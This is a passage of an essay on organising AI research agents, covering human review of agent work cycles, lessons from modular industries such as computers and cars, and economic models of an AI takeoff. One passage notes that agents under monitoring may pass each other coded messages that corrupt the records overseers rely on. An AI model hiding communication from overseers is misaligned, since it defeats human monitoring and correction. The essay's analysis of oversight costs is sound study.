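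The review takes a fixed amount of time, so it slows research proportionally more as the research speeds up. Drexler's claim that oversight need not slow research is therefore most likely to hold for long training runs, where even human participation adds little delay. It fails for short cycles that need human approval.

A review can also save time by stopping a bad plan before the run. Suppose the reviewer is always available and catches every faulty plan, and that a faulty plan would otherwise waste the whole cycle. A two-hour review then saves time on average if the chance of a faulty plan is greater than 2/*T*, where *T* is the cycle length in hours. That threshold is 8.3% for a one-day cycle and 0.28%, or one plan in 360, for a 30-day cycle. Rong He estimates that one brief in sixteen goes off target, and at that rate the review would save time on cycles longer than 32 hours. For a one-hour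 cycle, the review can't save time unless the fault would have spoiled later cycles too.

This limits Ngo's argument. When runs last a month, a reviewer who never improves a plan but rejects one in a hundred saves the laboratory time, and a competitor who removed the reviewer would be slower. The pressure Ngo describes is real in one-hour cycles, where a laboratory that keeps the reviewer does so for reasons other than speed.

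### Reviewing later, or only some of the work

The laboratory can avoid the wait by starting the next cycle while a person reviews the last one. Suppose each cycle takes an hour, each review takes two hours, and the reviewer rejects one cycle in twenty. If the laboratory discards each rejected cycle and the two that followed it, it loses an average of nine minutes per cycle, compared with two hours if the agents wait for every review.

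Reviewing later removes the wait but takes just as much staff time. Agents that complete 168 cycles a week need 336 hours of review, which is full-time work for more than eight people. If the laboratory reviews a random tenth of the cycles, one person can do it in 34 hours a week. A fault that occurs in a single cycle then has a 10% chance of being found, while one that recurs in 22 cycles has a 90% chance. Sampling is therefore much more likely to catch recurring faults, such as an agent regularly comparing its results with weak baselines, than rare ones.

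With either method, humans lose the ability to stop an action before it happens. This matters little when the laboratory can restore the previous version of the code, but a great deal if an agent has sent data outside the laboratory or started a month-long training run. Even a reversible error can be hard to remove completely, because other agents may have read the faulty result and based their own notes on it.

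Later review also depends on the records, so it is less reliable if the agents pass each other learned messages or if their reasoning is spread over many logs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that monitoring can itself corrupt the records, because agents may come under pressure to send each other coded messages if the overseer's constraints conflict with the agents' objectives.

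A laboratory can keep most of the speed by requiring approval only before steps that are expensive or hard to undo. Suppose a project consists of 200 one-hour trials, done in sequence, and then a 30-day training run, and that each review takes two hours. Reviewing every trial and the plan for the training run would add 402 hours to 920, or 44%. Reviewing only the plan would add two hours. The plan would then be based on 200 trials that nobody had checked, and the reviewer could find a fault in one of them only if the agents had kept its code and training curves in a form a person can read.

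## What the history of modular industries predicts

A laboratory that keeps its reviewers and separate stages may lose customers to a rival that integrates everything. Computer makers and carmakers have faced a similar choice for decades. Some used an interdependent architecture, in which engineers must design a product's parts together. Others used a modular architecture, in which fixed interfaces let separate teams or suppliers change their parts independently. The best-known theory of when each one wins comes from Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School.

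### Christensen's theory

Companies usually improve a product faster than customers can use the improvements, so a product that starts out too weak for most people eventually does more than they need. In a 2004 talk transcribed in Asymco's *Ten years ago* (2014), Christensen recalled having to stop typing to let Intel's 286 chip catch up. By 2004, Intel's chips were far faster than ordinary office work required.

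While a product performs worse than customers need, they pay for better performance, and companies that design all the parts together can provide the most. A standard interface fixes some design choices in advance, so engineers must give up some of the performance that is technically possible. Once performance is more than good enough, customers stop paying extra for it and care more about getting exactly what they want, quickly and cheaply. Modular suppliers then win because they can upgrade one part without redesigning the others and combine the best parts from different makers.

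Christensen also predicted that most of the profit would go to whoever makes the part that limits performance. That part gets an interdependent design, and the parts around it have to adapt. In personal computers, the processor and operating system limited performance, so companies like Dell built modular machines around them. In the BlackBerry, an early smartphone, the device itself was the limit, so the processor had to adapt to it.

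Integrated and specialised firms can succeed in the same industry at the same time. Christensen, Verlinden and Westerman (2002), in *Disruption, disintegration and the dissipation of differentiability*, conclude that integrated firms will often dominate the most demanding part of a market while specialised firms dominate the rest.

The Christensen Institute's *Modularity Theory* gives three conditions for a modular interface. Both sides must know which properties of a part matter, they must be able to measure those properties, and the parts must not affect each other in unpredictable ways. The interface in the learning-rate example passed on only final losses. It failed the first condition because nobody had specified that the early jump in the loss mattered, although anyone could measure it.

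### How the computer industry came apart

Until the 1960s, computer makers designed each new machine from scratch, and customers' old programs would not run on it. IBM's System/360, introduced in the mid-1960s, was the first modular family of computers. IBM meant to make all the parts itself, but the interfaces were easy to copy, and by the early 1970s other companies were selling cheaper and often faster storage and memory that plugged into IBM's machines.

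In 1981 IBM launched a personal computer with a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft. At the time, IBM had 70% of the market for mainframes, the large computers that companies used, and 95% of the profits, according to *Skate to Where the Money Will Be*, by Christensen, Raynor and Verlinden. Other companies soon copied the personal computer, and most of the industry's profits went to Intel and Microsoft.

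Baldwin (2017), in *Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry*, follows the change through companies' stock-market values.

| Year | Leading companies | Structure of the industry |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | IBM, with more than half of the total value | Integrated firms hold the top five places |
| 1990 | IBM, much reduced; Microsoft fifth, Intel sixth | Integrated firms still dominate |
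| 1995 | Microsoft, then IBM, then Intel | Specialised firms hold about three-quarters of the value |
| 2000 | Cisco; IBM fifth | No integrated firms remain among the leaders |

Christensen's account of Digital Equipment, a leading maker of mid-sized computers, explains why established firms didn't switch. Digital needed gross profit margins of about 45% on machines that typically sold for $250,000. Its managers could invest in half-million-dollar computers that their best customers wanted, with 60% margins, or in $2,000 personal computers that those customers couldn't use, with margins heading towards 20%. The company began to collapse in about 1988, along with every other maker of mid-sized computers.

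The timing fits the theory less well. Apple's integrated Macintosh was easier to use and crashed less than IBM's personal computer, which Christensen called "prematurely modular". Yet IBM-compatible machines outsold the Macintosh during the 1980s, when, by Christensen's account, processors were still too slow. Buyers apparently cared about low prices and a wide choice of programs before performance was good enough.

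### What separate experiments are worth

The economist Carliss Baldwin and her colleague Kim Clark attribute System/360's success to the value of options. IBM fixed a set of design rules, covering the architecture, the interfaces and the tests each part had to pass. Many teams could then experiment at once, and IBM or its customers could keep the results that worked. Harvard Gazette's *The impact of modularity on the computer industry* (2000) quotes their description of the earlier problem, that only entirely new systems could use new technology.

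Baldwin illustrates the gain with a computer that has four parts. The new design of each part is equally likely to be worth $20 more or $20 less than the old one. If two turn out better and two worse, a maker with a modular design can keep the two better ones and gain $40, while a maker with an interdependent design has to accept all four or none and gains nothing.

On average, the modular maker gains $40 and the interdependent one $15, so the modular design is better as long as its rules reduce the value of the computer by less than $25. If the makers try five designs of each part, or five complete computers, the average gains rise to $77.50 and about $45. The advantage of modularity is then about $33, so extra experiments can justify more restrictive rules. AI agents that make experiments cheaper should have the same effect if the gains add up when the laboratory combines the parts, but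 in AI research they often don't.

Baldwin contrasts options with a series of necessary steps, as in a steel mill. The slowest step limits the whole mill, so unpredictable results do harm and it helps if one firm controls every step. With options, unpredictable results help, because the maker can discard the bad ones. A research cycle is a series of necessary steps, while twenty alternative experiments are options. This suggests keeping each cycle together and spreading alternative cycles among many agents, as Anthropic did when each of its agents tested its own hypotheses about how to supervise stronger models.

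Baldwin warns that a design can become modular too early. If engineers don't yet understand how the parts interact, a dependency they missed can cause delays or make the whole system fail. She treats this ignorance as the main reason to keep tasks together.

### When the links between parts change

Even a good division into parts can become outdated. Henderson and Clark (*Architectural Innovation*, 1990) studied the makers of machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. They define an architectural innovation as a change in how a product's parts fit together that keeps the basic idea behind each part. The industry went through four such changes, and each time a new company took the lead.

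Kasper Instruments had about half the market in 1973. Its machines pressed a stencil called a mask against the wafer, which could damage both. A newer kind held the mask a tiny distance away, so the mechanism that set the gap had to be very accurate, which depended on how it fitted with the rest of the machine. Kasper slightly modified its existing mechanism. When customers complained, it blamed errors in their processing, which had been the usual cause of problems with the old machines. Its engineers examined Canon's rival machine and decided it was a copy of theirs, because they didn't consider the redesigned gap mechanism important. Canon took 67% of sales of the new kind and Kasper took 8%. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

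The same thing happened to GCA, which sold 55% of a later generation of machines. GCA organised its engineers by component, so few of them were responsible for how the parts worked together. Nikon changed how the parts interacted and sold 70% of the next generation, while GCA sold 12%. Henderson and Clark acknowledge that other problems, including turnover among Kasper's managers, contributed to these failures.

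AI research has gone through a similar change. When laboratories trained models mainly on existing text, one team could prepare the data before another started training. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks, so it produces much of its training data as it learns. The network, the optimiser and the processors are familiar, but data and training now depend on each other constantly. A pipeline designed for the older method would put a handoff between the two.

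*The Modularity Trap* (Chesbrough and Kusunoki, 1999) warns that companies organised around modular parts can struggle when the technology becomes interdependent again, because after years of buying standard parts they may no longer understand how the parts work together. In the 1990s, for example, a new type of disk-drive recording head needed disks and electronics designed to match it. *Towards a dynamics of modularity* (2005), which also draws on the disk-drive industry, adds that companies' established habits make the mismatch between their organisation and the technology worse.

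Harvard Business Review's *The Other Disruption* (2016) lists an integrated organisation among three factors that usually explain how established firms survive a change of architecture. A laboratory could also reorganise its agents by rewriting their instructions, much faster than GCA could reorganise its engineers. But Kasper's trouble began when it failed to notice the change, and agents that see only their own stage could easily miss one too.

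### Cars did not follow computers

In the 2004 talk, Christensen said that cars were going the way of computers. Suppliers were delivering whole subsystems, such as a complete chassis, and General Motors and Ford had turned their parts divisions into separate companies, Delphi and Visteon. Christensen argued that both carmakers had sold the businesses where the future profits would be. Delphi filed for bankruptcy the next year and Visteon in 2009. (General Motors went bankrupt in 2009 too, so assembling cars was no safer.)

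Carmakers borrowed the idea of modularity from personal computers. They embraced modules and outsourcing in the late 1990s, then took back control after seeing the risks and costs (Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae, 2015). At one company that MacDuffie (2013) studied, the computer analogy made it harder to learn how modules affected one another. MacDuffie, Jacobides and Tae (2024) found that the modularity of electric cars had been overstated and that the industry's structure had hardly changed, though many people had expected electric cars to succeed where the earlier attempt failed.

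Henderson and Clark use a car hood to show why car design is hard to divide. When one company made a hood from thinner, stronger steel, the hood vibrated with the engine. The company's design methods had worked with the old steel, though nobody knew quite why. A hood designer can't prevent the vibration without knowing about the engine, and AI training has many interactions like this between parts.

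An industry can also become less modular. *The Power of Integrality* describes how Shimano made its bicycle components less modular and turned a competitive industry into a near-monopoly. In the 1980s, it designed gear levers, chains and gear-changing mechanisms to work together.

Critics also question the theory itself. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* finds that many of Christensen's cases lack at least one of the theory's four elements, which include products that improve beyond what customers need. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson attribute the troubles of IBM and Microsoft to conflict between old and new businesses within each firm. By their account, IBM could have struggled with personal computers whatever their architecture. In *Disruptive Innovation*, Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) accept that some established firms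 survived when the theory predicted failure, often by setting up independent units. They have revised the theory several times.

These criticisms make the theory unreliable for predicting which company will win. Its explanation of why interfaces limit performance is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on how many companies behaved as Christensen expected.

### Making or buying, and Hanson's claim

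A firm can use modular parts and still make them all itself, as IBM tried to do with System/360. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because buying everything from others has its own costs, such as finding suppliers and negotiating contracts. In his account, a firm grows until doing one more task itself costs as much as buying it.

For example, a laboratory might pay an outside company $50,000 for an evaluation and spend another $10,000 on the contract and on protecting its secrets. If its own staff would cost $70,000 for the same work, it should buy the evaluation. But if the evaluation has to change every week as the research develops, the contract and secrecy costs might rise to $30,000, and the laboratory should do the evaluation itself.

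Oliver Williamson developed this idea from the 1970s on. He argued that buying is riskiest when one side has to invest in something that is useful only with a particular partner. The partner can then demand better terms, because no contract can cover every situation in advance. Two companies in this position often merge, or one of them starts making what it used to buy.

Robin Hanson relies on this literature in *How Lumpy AI Services?* to argue that efficiency doesn't usually produce giant firms. He says that firms tend to benefit from making something in-house when it needs tight coordination with their main decisions or when contracts are hard to write, and that otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

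The computer industry's history supports Hanson, since specialised firms replaced integrated ones in about fifteen years. Langlois (2003), in *The vanishing hand*, goes further and describes the large integrated companies of the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries as a temporary episode in a long history of increasing specialisation.

That episode, however, lasted most of a century, and efficiency was a large part of the reason. Baldwin reports that the largest oil refineries grew from 500 barrels a day in 1866 to 6,500 in 1879. Steelmakers saved a great deal by moving metal between stages while still molten, which required close control of the whole process. A research agent that keeps its context from one stage to the next makes a similar saving.

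Specialisation also doesn't keep firms small. Microsoft and Intel each dominated one layer of the industry, and by 1995 both were among its three most valuable companies. Training a large AI model is a large fixed cost, so the model layer may also have only a few firms. Within that layer, a general model does thousands of tasks. Even if Hanson is right that no company will do everything, the model makers could still be the large "lumps" that worried Drexler's critics.

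### Laboratories and independent tool makers

The market for AI coding agents, the main tools of automated research, has both integrated and modular companies. Anthropic trains Claude and sells Claude Code, the agent that runs on it. OpenAI trains models for its own agent, Codex, including a version of GPT-5 that it released in September 2025. Moonshot AI trains its Kimi models to direct its own swarm of subagents, and lets anyone download some of the models. Cursor, by contrast, began as a code editor that ran on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others.

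Cursor announced annualised revenue of about $1 billion in November 2025. The next month, Anthropic announced that Claude Code had also reached $1 billion in November, so independence had not stopped Cursor from matching an integrated rival's revenue. But Cursor had to pay its model suppliers out of that revenue, and Christensen's theory predicts that those suppliers will earn most of the profit as long as models limit what the tools can do.

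Tool makers have since moved towards integration. Cursor released Composer, its own coding model, in October 2025, and followed it in March 2026 with Composer 2, which it built by further training Kimi K2.5, a downloadable model from Moonshot AI. A company can train a downloaded model to fit its instructions and tools, but if it rents a model, it can change only the instructions and tools. Christensen described a similar difference between operating systems. Programmers could change Linux to suit their applications but had to accept Windows as it was.

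Williamson's risk has also appeared. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, another coding tool, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with only a few days' notice. A tool maker that had spent months adapting its product to one model could lose much of that work in such a dispute, which is a reason to own a model even if it is slightly worse.

It is less clear how much a model gains from being trained with its own tools. In Prime Intellect's August 2026 trial, changing the software around Kimi K3 made no clear difference. The best Claude run finished about 200 steps ahead of the better Kimi run, though some runs lasted longer than others. Joint training also brought little gain to most of the teams in Zeng and colleagues' study. This suggests that an outside group with a good research setup can do about as well as the model's developer, if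 the developer sells the group the same model.

However, the developer can use a new model before anyone else. Suppose a new generation arrives every six months, does research 1.5 times as fast as the last, and goes on sale three months after the developer starts using it. An outside group uses the previous generation half the time and gets 17% less done than the developer. If generations arrive every three months, the outside group is always one generation behind and gets 33% less done. This advantage comes from owning the model, and the developer would have it even if it divided its own research among many separate services.

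### Can research ability be good enough?

In Christensen's theory, modular suppliers take over once customers have more performance than they can use. Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business, objects that many customers may never reach that point, as Every's *Disrupting Disruption Pt. 2* explains. A laboratory that uses AI for research seems to be such a customer. A word processor only needs to keep up with its typist, but a better research agent helps build the next model, which is a better research agent. A laboratory in a race also wants to be ahead of its rivals, and no fixed level of ability guarantees that.

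This is true of research as a whole but not of every stage. In the 100-minute cycle used earlier, writing the code took 20 minutes. If a better agent writes it in one minute, the cycle takes 81 minutes, and doubling the agent's speed again would save only half a minute. As long as the code is reliable, the laboratory then has little reason to pay for a better coding agent and can use the cheapest. Choosing experiments better would still help, because it could remove whole cycles.

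The result will probably be a mixture of services and integrated agents, much like the split between demanding and less demanding customers that Christensen and his co-authors expected. Services could take over the stages that agents do reliably and whose results are easy to check, while one agent keeps deciding what to try. Few stages have reached that point, and OpenAI's agents still fail most complex coding tasks for inference. Laboratories will also find harder uses for better agents, so a stage that seems ready for a service with one generation of models may need the best available agent again in the next.

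In computers, cars and silicon-wafer machines, dividing the work went well only where engineers understood how the parts affected one another. The same should be true when the engineers are AI agents.

The history of modular industries is a weaker guide to how many companies will do AI research, or how soon that number will change. About thirty years passed between System/360 and the point at which specialised firms held most of the industry's value. A laboratory whose models improve several times a year could gain a large lead long before such a shift, even if modular suppliers would eventually have caught up. Many firms in these industries also lost because their people, habits or sales margins were hard to change, whereas a laboratory can replace a group of agents in a day.

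## From faster projects to the pace of a takeoff

The size of such a lead depends on whether faster research keeps speeding up the research that follows. Economists study this with models adapted from the theory of economic growth. The usual models treat a laboratory's research effort as a single number, so they leave out how the laboratory organises its work. Newer ones add limits on how many researchers can work usefully at once, or on how many experiments the chips can run. The choice between services and integrated agents affects a takeoff mainly through these limits.

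### The standard model of research feedback

Eth and Davidson (2025) give the best-known version in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. They ask what happens once AI can do all AI research, if the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. These researchers find further improvements, but each is harder to find than the last.

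Their simplest example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings get faster, and an endless series of them would take only eight months in total. If every doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows.

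Eth and Davidson define *r* as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, the point where each doubling needs twice as much research as the last. Epoch AI's central estimate of *r* is 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimate for computer chess is 0.8.

Economists usually write the model as

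d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

where *A* is the level of the software, *R* is research effort and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent *λ* measures how much progress speeds up when effort rises. It is below 1 if researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". With fixed chips and full automation, *R* grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of the software is proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). It rises over time if *λ* is greater than *β*, and *r* equals *λ*/*β*.

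In this equation, doubling the researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2^*λ*, however many there are already. If *λ* is 0.5, a millionfold increase makes research a thousand times faster, and a laboratory would do a year's work in about nine hours, which is less time than a single large training run takes. Eth and Davidson discuss limited experiments and long training runs as obstacles, and suggest that better algorithms could reduce both obstacles, but their equation has no limit on the number of useful researchers.

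Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out another odd consequence of assuming that only total effort counts. Enough first-year computer science students could then do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates how efficiently AI does a research task from what share of research tasks it can do at all, and fast progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other. An intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. The model still treats *λ* as constant and leaves out the chips that experiments need.

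### A ceiling on useful researchers

In July 2026, Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, described a limit on how much extra researchers can speed up progress. A second factory that copies the first doubles production, but a second research team that copies the first adds almost nothing, because having the same idea twice is no better than having it once (Trammell, 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*). Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing changes.

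In symbols, effective research is

min(*R*, *P*)

where *R* is the raw research effort and *P* is the parallelisation ceiling, the amount of effort that a laboratory can use productively at one time with its present tools. Better tools raise the ceiling. Trammell gives the example of Anthropic's agent teams, which let one project use more computing at once. He thinks that the ceiling has rarely mattered in the past because researchers were scarcer than ways to use them.

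Trammell distinguishes three cases, according to how fast the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the standard result holds.
- If it rises more slowly than effort, but faster than steady growth requires, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough for steady exponential growth, automating research raises the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

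Replacing *R* with min(*R*, *P*) in the standard equation shows how much this can matter. Suppose *λ* is 1 and *β* is 0.7, which makes *r* about 1.4, the estimate for image recognition. If the ceiling *P* doubles whenever the software doubles, each doubling takes 81% as long as the one before. If the ceiling rises by 80% per doubling, then once it becomes the limit, each doubling takes 90% as long. If it rises by 62%, every doubling takes the same time, and if it rises by 41%, each takes 15% longer than the last. *r* is the same in all four cases, so past data on *r* can't show whether there would be an explosion.

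The ceiling may also make no difference for years. Suppose research effort grows tenfold a year, and the ceiling starts at 30 times present effort and triples every year. Effort reaches the ceiling when 10^*t* = 30 × 3^*t*, which gives *t* = log 30 / log(10/3), or about 2.8 years. Until then, the laboratory can use every researcher it adds. After five years, effort is 100,000 times its present level but the ceiling is 7,290 times present effort, so about 93% of the effort achieves nothing.

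Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to raise the ceiling sharply, but only once. New copies of a model start with the same knowledge and context, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. In the example, a one-time tenfold jump in the ceiling would postpone the limit by 1.9 years. Making the ceiling grow sixfold a year instead of threefold would postpone it by 3.8 years, so steady improvement in tools for dividing and merging work would help more than the jump.

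Automation could also speed up research without adding researchers, if each copy becomes more intelligent and better at judging what to try. Trammell adds that AI models presumably won't leave a laboratory to start a competitor, and that developers could eventually make groups of models more varied than human teams. At present such groups are much less varied, because copies of one model make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

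### Measuring the ceiling

Researchers have barely studied how high the ceiling is. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small GPT model more efficiently, for the same length of time. The experimenters would look for the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way, then measure how much that size changes with better coordination tools. The time has to stay fixed because a longer project also uses up the easy ideas, and that would look like an effect of adding agents.

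The groups would also need chips in proportion to their size. If a hundred agents shared the eight GPUs that one agent had used, they might stop improving because they had to wait for machines, even if they coordinated perfectly.

Trammell's full paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, also suggests studying the history of the nanoGPT speedrun. Improvements that work independently could have been found at the same time, whereas those that help only in combination probably had to be found one after another. The agents in Prime Intellect's speedrun trial found both kinds.

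Prime Intellect's 18 models found similar ideas with no contact with one another, which hints at a low limit on what agents can achieve without coordinating. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) credits Trammell with a related point, that a growing population of AI researchers would probably do the easily divided tasks first. Each further increase in their number would then help less, so extrapolating from small groups could overstate what larger ones would achieve.

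### When experiments are the limit

Even perfectly coordinated researchers need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs used the rest.

Economists describe how far one input can replace another with a formula that, for AI research, gives the speed of software progress as

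[0.5 × *K*^*ρ* + 0.5 × *L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

where *K* is computing and *L* is the thinking that AI researchers supply, both set to 1 today. The parameter *ρ* measures how well one can replace the other. When it is negative, progress has a maximum speed however much thinking the laboratory adds. The table gives the speed, as a multiple of today's, when *K* stays at 1. At *ρ* = 0, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*, which has no maximum.

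| AI research labour | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = −0.2 | *ρ* = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 32 | 5.7 |

Epoch AI has used −0.4, an estimate from a study of labour and machinery in American factories, to argue that an intelligence explosion without new chips would soon stall. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) gives several reasons to distrust that estimate. The ratio of labour to machinery in such studies often varies only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. The studies also cover too short a period to capture all of the factories' adaptation, and longer-run estimates are closer to zero.

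Davidson's best argument is that chips matter only because they run experiments. If a laboratory makes training twice as efficient, it can run twice as many experiments of the same quality on the same chips. This argument would be weaker if only experiments close to the size of the largest models counted. But the number of those that the world's chips could run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, and progress did not slow. This is fairly good evidence that chips do not tightly limit progress, but it is not conclusive, because the number of researchers was also rising quickly and could have made up for the fall in large experiments.

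Davidson concludes that *ρ* is most likely between −0.2 and 0, partly because, after talking to AI researchers, he finds a maximum speed below ten times today's implausible. Someone who finds a low maximum plausible has little reason to accept that part of his argument. He gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements could be worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year, without new hardware.

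A direct estimate for AI research would be better than one from factories. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to make one from 2014–2024 data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026). Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### More copies or faster thinking

Some research has to happen in order even when chips are plentiful. *The Novelty Bottleneck* describes a task as a series of decisions, some of which a person has to make because an agent can't work them out from what it already knows. Better agents leave fewer such decisions, but a task twice as long still takes a person about twice the effort. Extra agents can do the routine parts of a project in parallel, but they can't shorten the chain of insights that connects those parts. Jacky Liang, who developed the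 model, thinks this explains why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI to compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years rather than five to ten months.

Liang's argument is about human judgement, and it assumes that the agent doesn't learn during a task. If AI supplies the insights, a project may need just as many in a row, but each can take less time. If a project needs 40 successive insights and each takes a day of thought, a thousand copies of the model would still need 40 days, unless one of them saw a shortcut. A model that thinks ten times as fast would need four days.

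Davidson makes the same distinction when he objects that economic estimates of *ρ* account for adding workers but not for making them smarter or faster. In a survey he reports, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best rather than the average. The median guess was six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that one better researcher may contribute more than several extra ones.

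The length of the whole development cycle is another limit that extra researchers can't remove. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares how much a better model speeds up research with how quickly research gets harder. If the ratio, which I will call *F*, is above 1, improvements compound from one cycle to the next. As a laboratory adds research effort, the rate at which they compound approaches

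ln *F* / *τ*

where *τ* is the time before an improvement returns to the laboratory in the form of a better model. If *F* is 2 and *τ* is six months, the effect of an improvement can double at most once every six months. If handoffs and waiting lengthen the cycle to seven months, it can double at most once every seven months, no matter how many agents the laboratory adds.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that each generation of AI may need some minimum time. Progress would accelerate while laboratories shortened the time each generation takes, then settle into very fast but steady exponential growth once they reached the minimum.

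### Which structure sets the pace

Different limits can set the pace at different points in one takeoff. Suppose a new generation of model takes 40 research cycles in a row. In each cycle, an agent spends a day working out what the last results mean, then ten days coding and checking, which is work it could share with other agents. The training run takes another day.

One agent needs 480 days to finish the project. Ten agents that share the coding without overhead need 120 days, and a hundred need 84. Adding more hardly helps, because 80 of those days go to reasoning and training runs. If a better model then reasons and codes ten times as fast, a hundred agents need 44 days, 40 of them for training runs.

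At the start, separable work takes most of the time, so a divided structure is much faster. The pace of takeoff then depends on how quickly the parallelisation ceiling rises through better orchestrators, better ways to merge results, and agents that search in different places. An integrated agent can also use these improvements by starting subagents, but the gain still comes from dividing the work.

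Once coding is fast, dependent reasoning is about half of what remains. Integrated agents have the advantage here, because passing the reasoning from one agent to another adds delay without letting anything run in parallel. A two-hour handoff in every cycle would lengthen the 84-day project by 4% and the 44-day project by 7.5%. A laboratory in this position gains most from a model that thinks faster or judges better, and very little from running more copies.

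When experiments are the limit, neither structure can bring the project much below 40 days. To go faster, the laboratory has to shorten the training runs, run fewer cycles, or buy more chips and test several options in each cycle. The structure matters mainly because it affects which experiments the laboratory chooses, which favours an agent with the full record of earlier results or services that share a detailed log. When training runs are long, using separate services with human checks between them also adds relatively little delay.

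### A loop through many companies

A takeoff could span several laboratories. Drexler expected AI services from many developers to improve one another, and in Burtsev's model such a loop could sustain itself even if no company could sustain one alone. Suppose two companies each have a ratio of 0.8 on their own, so their improvements fade from one cycle to the next. If each also gains 0.3 from the other's improvements, the combined ratio is 1.1, and progress compounds.

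Burtsev simulated three closed laboratories and an open network of three research groups. The open network had a fifth less research effort and a longer delay before improvements returned, but it passed from his threshold for human-level AI to his threshold for superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for the closed laboratories. He chose the amount of sharing and the other values to illustrate the mechanism, so the simulation shows only that a distributed takeoff could be fast. Companies that keep their best methods secret would share much less than he assumed.

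The abstract of *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) describes a similar effect between fields of research. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research in all of them.

### Evidence from inside the laboratories

Anthropic's figures on its own work fit the first stage of the example, in which separable work speeds up most. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks both figures overstate the real gain. Taken at face value, the two figures would be consistent if AI made 86% of the work eight times as fast and left the rest unchanged. In that case,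 even if AI did that 86% instantly, output would rise only about sevenfold.

In April, Claude also made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer who supervised it estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Fixes like these can mostly be made in parallel.

The evidence on dependent reasoning is weaker. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn in an open-ended investigation, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers with what the researcher had done. It preferred the best model's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The increase suggests that Claude is improving at the decisions that extra copies speed up least. The results don't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers,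 because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had made mistakes.

These figures measure how much people and agents produce, not how fast the models improve. A lab short of chips could get four times as much work from its staff and still improve its models at nearly the same pace as before.

Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in July 2026, try to estimate the feedback itself. Their condition for acceleration that sustains itself without more people or chips is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

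- the return to research, a measure much like *r*, which they put at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year
- the proportional gain in research effort from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models
- the number of points that the index rises when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, which they put at 6.5

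The second number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If research at Anthropic really became four times as productive over that period, the gain was about 9% per point, a little over half of what the loop needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, so this estimate doesn't rule out an acceleration soon.

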